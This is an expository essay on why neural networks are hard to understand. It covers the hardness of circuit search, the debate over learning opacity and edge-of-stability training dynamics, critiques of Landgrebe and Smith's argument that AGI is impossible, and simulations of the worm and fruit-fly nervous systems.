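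Finding a circuit that works for all possible inputs is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can match the network on the examples researchers tested but fail on others. A fast method may find a circuit that fits the known examples, but is unlikely to find one guaranteed to work for every input.

They also found problems that a computer can solve quickly. One is to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, although a network with superposition may have no such neurons. Another is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but may also contain superfluous neurons. The search can be fast because the whole network works and, except in trivial cases, an empty one does not. Removing the neurons one by one, in any order, must therefore break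 the circuit at some point. An experimenter can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, and practical problems are sometimes much easier. People can translate the single-input problems into logic puzzles, for which very good general solvers exist. But Adolfi and colleagues warn that the evidence so far does not suggest that real networks are easy cases. They conclude that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, but that researchers should choose questions they can answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes ways to search for circuits that come with provable guarantees.

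The proofs also apply only to the questions they define. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network does modular addition by noticing a periodic pattern, guessing the algorithm behind it and testing the guess. They didn't search for the smallest set of neurons that could do the task. Researchers may not find such a pattern in another network, but a proof about exhaustive search doesn't rule it out. The proofs are stronger evidence against an automatic method that could find a perfect minimal circuit for any behaviour, which is close to what developers would need to guarantee that a large model is safe.

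### Studying the whole instead of the parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in an AI Frontiers commentary that researchers should stop expecting to explain large networks from their smallest parts. They note that meteorologists do not track single molecules and psychologists do not add up the contributions of single neurons. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the next. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

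They also cite disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In March 2025 Google DeepMind made its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

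Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a broad characteristic, such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often behave much as before when researchers delete entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

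Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic explanation need not start from the smallest parts. A mechanism can contain smaller mechanisms, as an organ contains cells, and an explanation at the higher level is no less mechanistic. Interpretability researchers' work supports this reply. The modular-addition circuit consists of patterns across hundreds of neurons, and attribution graphs connect features rather than single neurons. Other researchers have described whole networks even more coarsely. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers in the 1990s sorted the internal states of a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, into a few groups and could then describe its decisions as moves between those groups.

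The disagreement is therefore partly about where to start, but the two approaches also differ in what they can provide. Strengthening a pattern that correlates with honesty may be enough to control a model in familiar conditions, but someone who does not know how the model uses the pattern has little reason to expect the same effect in new ones.

Hinton's argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a large model does. If a paragraph could replace the model, engineers would not need it, just as they do not need Nanda and colleagues' network, which one line of code can replace. But the argument does not rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, such as the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin, in a model that also does many other things.

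A good explanation can help people find unusual cases, which matter most for safety, although Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that simplified explanations often leave them out. One of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had to close a list in computer code with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. Its circuit worked out how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and their tests confirmed this.

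## Explaining how training produces a neural network

What a network computes depends on the weights it got from training, so researchers can also try to explain the network by explaining how training produced those weights. Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for what people do not understand about this process, including how the weights change and why phenomena such as grokking occur.

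Engineers wrote the rule that changes a network's weights, whereas a biologist has to guess the equations that govern a population of animals. Engineers also have the starting weights, the data and the code, and they can record every step. Stein and Raidl stress that even these engineers often do not understand how the network learns. Lack of access cannot be the cause. Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the learning process itself and argue that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

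### Three properties of training

When the network trains on one example at a time, the update rule for a single weight is

wᵢ(n+1) = wᵢ(n) − ε gᵢ(w(n), x, y).

Here wᵢ(n) is the i-th weight after n steps, x is an input such as a picture, and y is its correct label. As before, ε is the learning rate and gᵢ is the slope of the loss for that weight. The slope depends on all the weights, w(n), not just on wᵢ.

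How a training step changes one weight depends on the values of the others. For example, a network with two weights in a chain has the output w₁w₂x. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the input x and the target y are both 1, w₁ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. If w₂ is 0.5, the output is too low and one training step raises w₁ to 0.575. If w₂ is 2, the output is correct and w₁ doesn't change. If w₂ is 3, the output is too high and w₁ falls to 0.2. The change in w₂ likewise depends on w₁. A large network has millions or billions of weights that affect one another in this way.

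Stein and Raidl pick out three properties of the process and link each to a kind of understanding.

| Property | In training | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to initialisation | The method of choosing the starting weights affects how fast and how well the network learns | Pragmatic understanding, because engineers can seldom anticipate the effect of their choice |
| Feedback | Each change in a weight alters the slopes that determine later changes | Theoretical analysis, so researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics |
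| Sensitivity to training data | The content and order of the examples affect the result | Pragmatic understanding, and perhaps unification |

The reliance on experiments matters because machine-learning experiments have known weaknesses. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 critique in which Moritz Herrmann and colleagues complain that researchers often design experiments to favour the result they want, look mainly at performance, and leave important concepts vague. The claim about unification is tentative because Stein and Raidl know of no study that tests whether an explanation of training on one dataset also holds for others.

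### Different recipes and nearby starting points

Engineers draw the starting weights at random. As evidence for the first property, Stein and Raidl cite a 2010 comparison by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio of two methods for drawing them. Both methods draw weights evenly from a range around zero, but the ranges differ in width. Stein and Raidl report that, for one type of neuron, the choice of method changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.

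This is a large effect, but it isn't sensitive dependence in the strict sense, which concerns two starting points very close together. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the older recipe draws weights between −0.032 and 0.032, and the newer one between −0.055 and 0.055. Switching recipes changes nearly every weight and makes the typical weight 1.7 times as large. Stein and Raidl call the change small because the recipes differ in only one parameter, but they admit that this depends on what counts as small.

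Stein and Raidl's other main example has a simple explanation. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network learned with one recipe for setting its starting weights and failed to learn with another. The network's neurons output zero whenever their total input was negative, and for such neurons the usual recipe weakens the signal by a factor of √2 in every layer. After 30 layers the signal is about 33,000 times too weak, and training stalls. Making the starting weights √2 times as large solves the problem. Stein and Raidl say that engineers have few principled guidelines for choosing a recipe, but this correction is one, and researchers found it by working out why a recipe failed.

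In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten classes, then trained it again with everything the same except the starting value of one weight in the first layer. They changed that weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. When training ended after 500 passes, both were about 90 per cent accurate.

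Summers and Dinneen repeated this 100 times, changing a different weight each time. On average, pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test pictures. When they redrew all the starting weights, the figure was 10.7 per cent, so changing one weight by less than a billionth had almost the same effect as changing them all. This is sensitive dependence in the strict sense, and it requires non-linearity. The same tiny change altered no predictions in a linear model, but a single hidden layer of neurons was enough to produce the instability.

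Havlík compares the result to deterministic chaos, as in the weather. Small differences grow in both, but the weather keeps changing, whereas the learning rate in this experiment shrank towards zero and the weights settled. Summers and Dinneen compared the finished networks and did not measure a Lyapunov exponent, which is the exponential rate at which small differences grow.

The accuracy of the 100 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points. Two networks typically disagreed on about 1,060 of the 10,000 test pictures, yet their totals of correct answers differed by only 20 or 30. After training a few networks, an engineer could have predicted the accuracy of the next one very well, but not which pictures it would get wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, networks disagreed on 20.6 per cent of the test pictures, but the standard deviation of their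 accuracy was only 0.09 percentage points.

A hospital that retrains a diagnostic network cannot assume that the new one will fail on the same patients, even if it is equally accurate. Engineers can reduce this problem by averaging the predictions of several networks. Summers and Dinneen found that averages of ten networks disagreed with each other on only 2.9 per cent of pictures, but required ten times as much training. Averaging five versions of a network saved during a single training run reduced disagreement to 6.1 per cent without extra training.

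The experiment also shows that full access has limits. Standard software for training networks does some sums in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding. These rounding differences alone produced networks that disagreed on 10.5 per cent of pictures. Engineers who want to repeat a run exactly must switch this behaviour off, which makes training about 15 per cent slower.

### One altered training image

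Stein and Raidl rely on an experiment in Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) to argue that networks are sensitive to their training data. Koh and Liang trained a network on 1,800 pictures to tell dogs from fish. They then altered one of those pictures too slightly for a person to see and retrained the network, which misclassified 16 of 30 test pictures of one particular dog. They also chose a separate alteration for each of 591 test pictures that the network had classified correctly. Altering one training picture per test picture reversed the answer for 57 per cent of them, and altering ten reversed it for all but one.

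Stein and Raidl infer that the two training runs followed different paths, and that nobody could have anticipated this by looking at the pictures. Both points are correct, but the design makes the experiment weak evidence about the complexity of training. Koh and Liang trained only the last layer, which is equivalent to logistic regression, an old statistical method that has none of the instability that Summers and Dinneen found in networks with hidden layers. The altered picture was also unusual, because it showed both a dog and a fish and was the training picture the network was least confident about. The alteration barely changed the pixels, but it changed the values that reached the last layer by about as much as a picture typically differs from the average of its class.

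Koh and Liang also did not find the alteration by luck. They calculated it with influence functions, which estimate how the trained weights would change if one training example were different. For a model with a single weight, removing one of n examples shifts the trained weight by about

shift ≈ g / (n × h),

where g is the slope of the loss on that example and h is the curvature of the average loss. With 1,800 examples, a slope of 0.9 and a curvature of 0.5, the weight shifts by 0.001. For many weights, g becomes a list and h a table, but the idea is the same. Someone who needs an exact calculation to foresee the effect of a change in the data does not yet have pragmatic understanding of it, but she can explain the effect and control it.

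The same calculation can trace a model's mistakes to their source. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They deliberately removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many other children. Its weights didn't make the cause clear, because 14 of the 127 patient characteristics had larger weights than being a child. For one misjudged child, the influence functions showed that each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential patient.

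The method assumes that the model does not change much. In a small convolutional network with all its layers trainable, the estimated effects of removing examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the real effects, but Koh and Liang measured the real effects by retraining the network from its existing weights. They left open how to handle larger changes, such as removing all of one hospital's patients from the training data.

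### The feedback that keeps training stable

Stein and Raidl blame feedback for the lack of a workable theory of how the individual weights change. Yet the best explanation of why training works at all is a feedback loop. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studied the simplest kind of training, in which every step uses all the training examples.

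Imagine the loss as a landscape and the network as a point moving down a valley. Let x be the point's distance from the valley floor and S the sharpness, which measures how steeply the walls curve upwards. Near the floor, the loss is ½Sx² plus a constant, and the update rule becomes

x′ = (1 − εS) x.

If the sharpness S is above 2/ε, where ε is the learning rate, the point overshoots the floor by more at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the swings shrink toward zero. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the swings are more than 100 times as wide.

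In 2021 Cohen and another group of colleagues found that the sharpness usually rises past this limit during training, although traditional theory supposed that training works because the sharpness stays below it. In a typical run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness passed the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below 200, and the swings shrank instead of growing out of control. This cycle repeated, while the loss fell over the long run. The researchers called this regime the edge of stability.

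A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let x again be the distance across the valley, and let the second weight, y, be the sharpness itself, with

loss = ½yx² − ay.

The term −ay, where a is a positive constant, makes the sharpness tend to rise, as it does in real networks for reasons that nobody has yet explained. The update rule for y is

y′ = y + ε(a − ½x²).

While the swings are small, the sharpness y rises. Once y passes 2/ε, the swings grow, and when x² exceeds 2a they push y down again. The rule also implies that, whatever the details of the swings, x² must average exactly 2a over any period in which y ends where it began.

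Cohen and colleagues applied this kind of averaging to real networks. Often several directions swing at once and affect one another, and the detailed motion is "complex and often chaotic". They replaced it with a smooth path through the middle of the swings, which they call the central flow. With one swinging direction, it follows

dw/dt = −ε (∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L and ∇S list the slopes of the loss and of the sharpness with respect to each weight, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/ε, so σ² can be calculated without following the swings. In the two-weight model, σ² is 2a.

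They tested the method on six types of network, with two loss functions each. The central flow generally stayed close to the weights of the real network, and it predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the swings. The flow is a coarse-graining of training in time, and the loss along it never rises, although the loss of the real network keeps going up and down.

The theory also supports pragmatic understanding. It implies that the learning rate both sets the speed of training and confines it to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/ε. Someone who doubles the learning rate can therefore expect, without calculating anything, that the network will move faster but stay in flatter parts of the landscape. The test used both pictures and a sorting task, which is some evidence that one explanation can cover different data. Stein and Raidl left this question about unification open.

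Calculating the central flow takes so much computation that it is practical only for small networks and small datasets. The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates, and with neurons whose output has a sharp corner, such as those of He and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues support it with experiments and informal reasoning, not proof. It also does not yet cover training on small random batches of examples, which is the usual method and the one Summers and Dinneen used. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a smooth path exists in that case, but they suggest that a theory might predict the loss even if it cannot predict the weights.

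Several papers have since developed the idea. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes a rival model that tracks the width of the swings at each moment. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the swings to reproduce how the sharpness overshoots the limit and falls back, which the central flow smooths away. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a formal limit of the ordinary update rule under certain conditions, a step towards the missing proof. According to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), averaging rod flow over the slower rise and fall of the swings gives the central flow. Researchers can therefore choose how much detail to keep.

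### Whether learning opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl argue that each of the three properties makes training harder to understand. They also argue that the properties are essential to how networks learn, so engineers could not remove them without changing the learning itself. They conclude that some of the opacity may therefore be irreducible, and that attempts to reduce it in existing methods "might be a pipe dream".

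The last step does not follow, because people can understand a property without removing it. The logistic map is still chaotic even when someone knows exactly why. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues left the feedback in place and used it to explain why training does not run out of control.

The argument also moves between levels of detail. Stein and Raidl define learning opacity broadly enough to include both the exact values of the weights and coarser properties, such as how fast training converges and what kind of solution it reaches. Sensitive dependence is a good reason to think nobody will predict the exact weights without running the training, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that the coarser properties can be predicted, since the 100 networks hardly varied in accuracy.

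But coarse quantities are not always predictable. The two networks that differed in one weight were 10 points apart in accuracy after three passes through the data. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments on small language models, some networks learned to copy a sequence and others of the same size never did, depending on their random start. Researchers have to find out separately for each quantity whether it depends on such details.

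A further difficulty with calling a lack of pragmatic understanding irreducible is that, on de Regt's view, such understanding can grow with scientists' skills. Stein and Raidl say that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation, but two of their three properties limit pragmatic understanding. For example, an engineer might once have had no idea why a 30-layer network failed to learn, but she can foresee the failure now that He and colleagues have done their calculation. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that finding the right level of coarse-graining may be a promising way forward.

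Their pessimism is more convincing about what a network learns. The central flow takes the loss landscape as given and does not use the fact that it belongs to a neural network. It can explain the path the weights take through the landscape, but not how the different layers contribute to it. Someone who knew the central flow of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied would still have to examine the network's weights to discover that it adds numbers using rotations.

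## The argument that a mind cannot be rebuilt because the brain is complex

Some critics think that no method, including training, could produce a machine with human-level intelligence. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first published in 2022), Landgrebe and Smith make the most detailed argument from complexity for this view. They deny that anyone could build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow.

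They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Slightly condensed, their argument runs as follows:

1. To build an AGI, people would need technology at least comparable to humans in intelligence.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
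3. To emulate a system's behaviour, people need a mathematical model that predicts this behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it in software, and an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim that AGI is impossible to the claim that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. They distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, and physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. It is mathematically impossible if no solution exists, whatever data, hardware or intelligence people have. Their example is a program that could tell whether any program will ever stop, which Turing proved cannot exist. They mean mainly that AGI is mathematically impossible.

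*In Our Own Image* (2024) introduces a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, in which contributors attacked different steps of the argument. In his contribution, *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) accepts the argument but rejects the book's title, because machines without general intelligence can still do great harm, for instance if people lose the skills they hand over to machines. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument unchanged in the second edition.

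### What they mean by a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. They give seven marks of a complex system and treat any one of them as sufficient:

- It is evolutionary, so its elements and their interactions change over time.
- The way its elements interact depends on which elements they are.
- Several of the fundamental forces of physics act in it together.
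- It is driven, meaning that a flow of energy keeps it away from equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on its context.
- It behaves chaotically.
- It is non-ergodic.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) counts the brain, all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. A definition this broad makes it easy to show that the brain is complex, but much harder to show that nobody can model a complex system well enough to engineer with it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model such systems partially and for limited purposes.

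They rely most on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one case equals the average over many cases at one time. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times her original money. The table shows what happens if everyone starts with 100 pounds.

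| Rounds | Expected average wealth | Median player's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 |
| 2 | £110 | £90 |
| 10 | £163 | £59 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

About 86 per cent of players have lost money after 100 rounds, but a few extremely lucky ones raise the average. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical player's prospects.

Yet the gamble is easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic produced the table. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. If so, their argument depends on irregularity rather than non-ergodicity, and they have to show that intelligent behaviour is too irregular to model.

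They also call complex systems non-Markovian, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last one or two steps. What a friend means by "the usual place" may depend on a conversation years ago. A model can deal with some of this by including more of the past in its description of the present, as a language model does when it calculates the next word from thousands of earlier ones. Unrecorded history is a more serious problem. A childhood accident may affect how a person hears a remark, but nobody knows how to read the traces it left in her brain.

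Landgrebe and Smith apply these ideas to machine learning. A network's error on test examples reliably predicts its future error only if future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the test. They argue that human behaviour never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic. But non-ergodicity alone does not change a distribution. A researcher who recorded 100 rounds of the gamble for each of thousands of players would know the next player's odds very well.

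Human behaviour does change for other reasons, and networks do fail on unfamiliar cases, as did one that relied on the space above patients' shoulders to detect Covid-19. This is a strong argument against guaranteeing how a system will behave, but a system without a guarantee may still work. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggests that the book's arguments may show that nobody can give formal safety guarantees for intelligent machines, not that nobody can build them.

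### Whether a machine has to emulate the brain

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) rejects the premise that emulation is the only route to artificial general intelligence. Emulating a system means going through the same internal steps, while simulating it requires only the same outputs for the same inputs. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing sums but does not emulate her, because it works in binary. Most AI researchers, he says, would be content with simulation. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly but still do not understand feathers. Researchers also do not have to match any particular brain, since people differ in intelligence and a machine would only have to come within the human range.

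Rapaport also accuses the book of demanding perfection, because it requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, although human drivers are nowhere near that reliable. Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that people cannot model even a parrot that masters a new situation while looking for food, at any level of exactness. This answers the charge of perfectionism but not the point about simulation, because they still assume that engineers must model a parrot before they can build a machine with its abilities.

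AI systems already do many things without a model of the brain. The book accepts that DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than people, but explains this by the game's fixed rules and small world. Language models are harder to explain this way because one model can translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Their artificial neurons resemble real ones only loosely, and their designers did not copy the brain's organisation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked participants to chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases when it was told to play a human character.

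That result matters because, as Rapaport reports, Landgrebe and Smith's book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. But they mean more by mastery than holding a five-minute chat. Fjelland repeats their example of how long to pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, how they feel, their social standing, and whether one of them has just looked at a phone. The typed chats tested very little of this ability to adjust to circumstances.

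### Their answer to language models

Landgrebe and Smith regard language models as partial models of a complex system. They consider a model's command of syntax a real but imperfect achievement, and deny that it amounts to general intelligence. Their opponents sometimes appeal to a theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not establish whether training will find the right weights, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas what counts as a good response keeps changing. They are right that the theorem alone does not show that AGI is possible, but the practical case for language models rests on their test results.

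Landgrebe and Smith therefore question the tests. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real faults in published software, and the best models scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. SWE-bench Pro includes private programs that models are unlikely to have seen, and leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released in 2025.

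A model that remembers an answer scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder tasks. They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible.

They do predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols that were not in their training. Taken literally, this is already false. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied correctly answered nearly all the sums it had not seen in training. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers had kept the problems secret until the contest.

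A more charitable reading is that machines fail in new kinds of situation. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, who gave language models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions and failed on large ones. But a large version is the same kind of puzzle with more steps. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, and the models did no better when the researchers gave them the method. The experiment is better evidence that the models fail at long sequences of steps than that they fail in new kinds of situation.

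Some of Landgrebe and Smith's own criteria remain unmet in late 2026. One of their examples of human competence is looking after young children in a playground, and no machine can take over that job, which requires quick physical action and good judgement about people in unplanned situations. Another criterion is reliable work in changing conditions. Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output, and they blame unreviewed code for costly failures. A system that needs such review does not yet cope with changing conditions as well as a competent engineer.

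They also argue that no suitable training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill behind everyday action. This is doubtful for physical skills, since a robot can record its own movements and their results. They say machines will never have consciousness or a will. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and their definition of AGI doesn't require consciousness if a machine copes well enough without it.

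### Whether emulation requires prediction

The premise that emulation requires a predictive model seems obvious for a bridge or an engine, but for a complex system it depends on whether the model must predict particular events or only general patterns, a distinction Hayek drew. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. A good weather model run for a simulated year will produce realistic storms on the wrong dates. It can't help someone choose a date for an outdoor wedding, but an engineer can use it to learn what storms a roof may face.

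An AGI would need to behave competently, not to do exactly what a particular person would have done. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict the brain's surroundings. But a human brain cannot predict its surroundings exactly either. People manage by observing what happens and adjusting their behavior, as a controller does when it keeps a chaotic system near a target.

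The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, examines a related argument, which he draws from their work:

1. Nobody can adequately model certain complex systems on a computer.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by adequately modelling these systems.
4. Therefore brains are not computers.

He finds that the argument uses "cope" in two senses. People don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model. If doing less well still counts as coping, a computer might also cope without an adequate model. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never made this argument, and they agreed that it was flawed.

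They still hold that the brain can respond suitably to an unfamiliar situation without preparation, which they call intelligence. But they describe themselves as strict materialists, so they believe that physical processes in the brain produce these responses. They do not identify any process that a machine could not carry out. Their case depends on the claim that people cannot learn enough about the brain to reproduce what it does.

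Engineers can also get the behaviour they want from a device without a model that could have predicted it. In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings (2024) ask what "artificial" means in "artificial intelligence" and raise the possibility of artefacts that evolve. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the designer's model always fixes the range of states a machine can have. Thompson's evolved circuit is an awkward case for them, because it did what he wanted by using physical effects that were in none of his models. It only told two tones apart, though, so it is no evidence that evolution could produce an AGI.

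A defender could correctly reply that every trained network is itself a mathematical model, since the computer runs equations with definite weights. But engineers can obtain such a model by training, without understanding the system that produced the data, so on this reading the premise no longer requires a scientific theory of the brain.

### Whether the limit is mathematical

The premise that nobody can model a complex system may mean that no known method works or that no method could work. Rapaport argues that the book asserts that no method could work but shows only that no known method does. It surveys existing types of model, but relies on the judgement of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for its claims about future mathematics. It says that success would take a discovery even greater than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that people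 before Newton might have said the same about physics. The book offers no proof about brains comparable to Turing's proof about programs.

Such a proof might not settle the practical question anyway. The book also cites an analytical solution of the n-body problem, a general formula for the paths of several bodies that attract one another by gravity, as an example of mathematical impossibility. Space agencies instead calculate the paths step by step on computers, and they have sent probes past all the planets.

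Landgrebe and Smith now argue more cautiously that people cannot obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to calculate a brain's behaviour, and that the human mind probably cannot create mathematics that captures a whole complex system. They do not deny that computers could do the calculation if people had those equations and conditions. These claims about measurement and human ability may be true, but they are weaker than a claim of mathematical impossibility, and better instruments or methods could overturn them.

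The comparison with perpetual motion has the same weakness. Physicists reject a machine that produces energy from nothing because it would violate the conservation of energy, a law supported by a vast number of experiments. No similarly well-supported law rules out a good model of a brain. Intelligent brains also exist in nature, unlike perpetual motion machines, so a physical system can at least be intelligent.

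The book draws heavily on a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018). Rapaport points out that Thurner and colleagues reject the view that complex systems are by nature incomprehensible and promise to show that it is wrong. They also call complex systems "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answered that the word refers to processes that run in nature, not to programs that run on computers, and that these processes follow laws people cannot fully work out. That may be the right reading of "algorithmic", but Landgrebe and Smith still disagree with Thurner and colleagues about whether people can understand complex systems.

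Turbulence is Landgrebe and Smith's favourite example in the book of a relatively simple complex system that, they say, cannot be modelled mathematically. When Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, they replied that the brain's blood vessels are full of it. But blood flows smoothly through most of these vessels because they are narrow. Engineers also design aircraft for turbulent air by combining approximate equations with wind-tunnel tests. Even if the brain were full of turbulence, a model would need to include the details of that turbulence only if thought depended on them.

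Some defenders of AGI overstate the opposite case by appealing to a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would mean specifying the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are right that the principle does not provide a way to obtain a model. But the number of particles matters only if a useful model has to describe every one. Breuer and colleagues predicted which genes a minimal cell needs without tracking each of its molecules. Neuroscientists will have to find out by experiment whether they can simplify a nervous system in a similar way, and those experiments are furthest along in small animals.

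### A worm and a fly

The adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Astral Codex Ten says that people still cannot model the worm's behaviour, and cites this in support of the book.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues reported using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recording how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what a model based on the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch, and the map omits these signals. The difficulty here was missing data, some of which the experiment supplied.

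Researchers can now model some of the worm's behaviour. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a simulation of 136 of its neurons connected to a virtual body. They adjusted the connections until the correlations between the model neurons' activity were similar to those in recordings from real worms. The simulated worm moved towards food along a zigzag path, as real worms do. The model leaves out much of what a worm does, such as laying eggs and learning to avoid harmful bacteria, but the reviewer's statement is still too sweeping.

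The fruit fly is a harder test and has given better results. In October 2024 a collaboration published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring to simulate more than 125,000 of these neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A connection's strength depends on the number of contact points between the two neurons, and the predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

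When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which other neurons could trigger this movement, and how sweet and bitter tastes would interact. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions that were tested. The same model identified the neurons that make a fly clean its antennae when something touches them.

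The model is very crude. All its neurons have the same electrical properties and are silent until something activates them. It leaves out hormones, learning and direct electrical connections between neurons. It also leaves out hunger, which makes a real fly react more readily to sugar. Its success therefore suggests that, for some behaviours, the wiring matters much more than the details the model omits.

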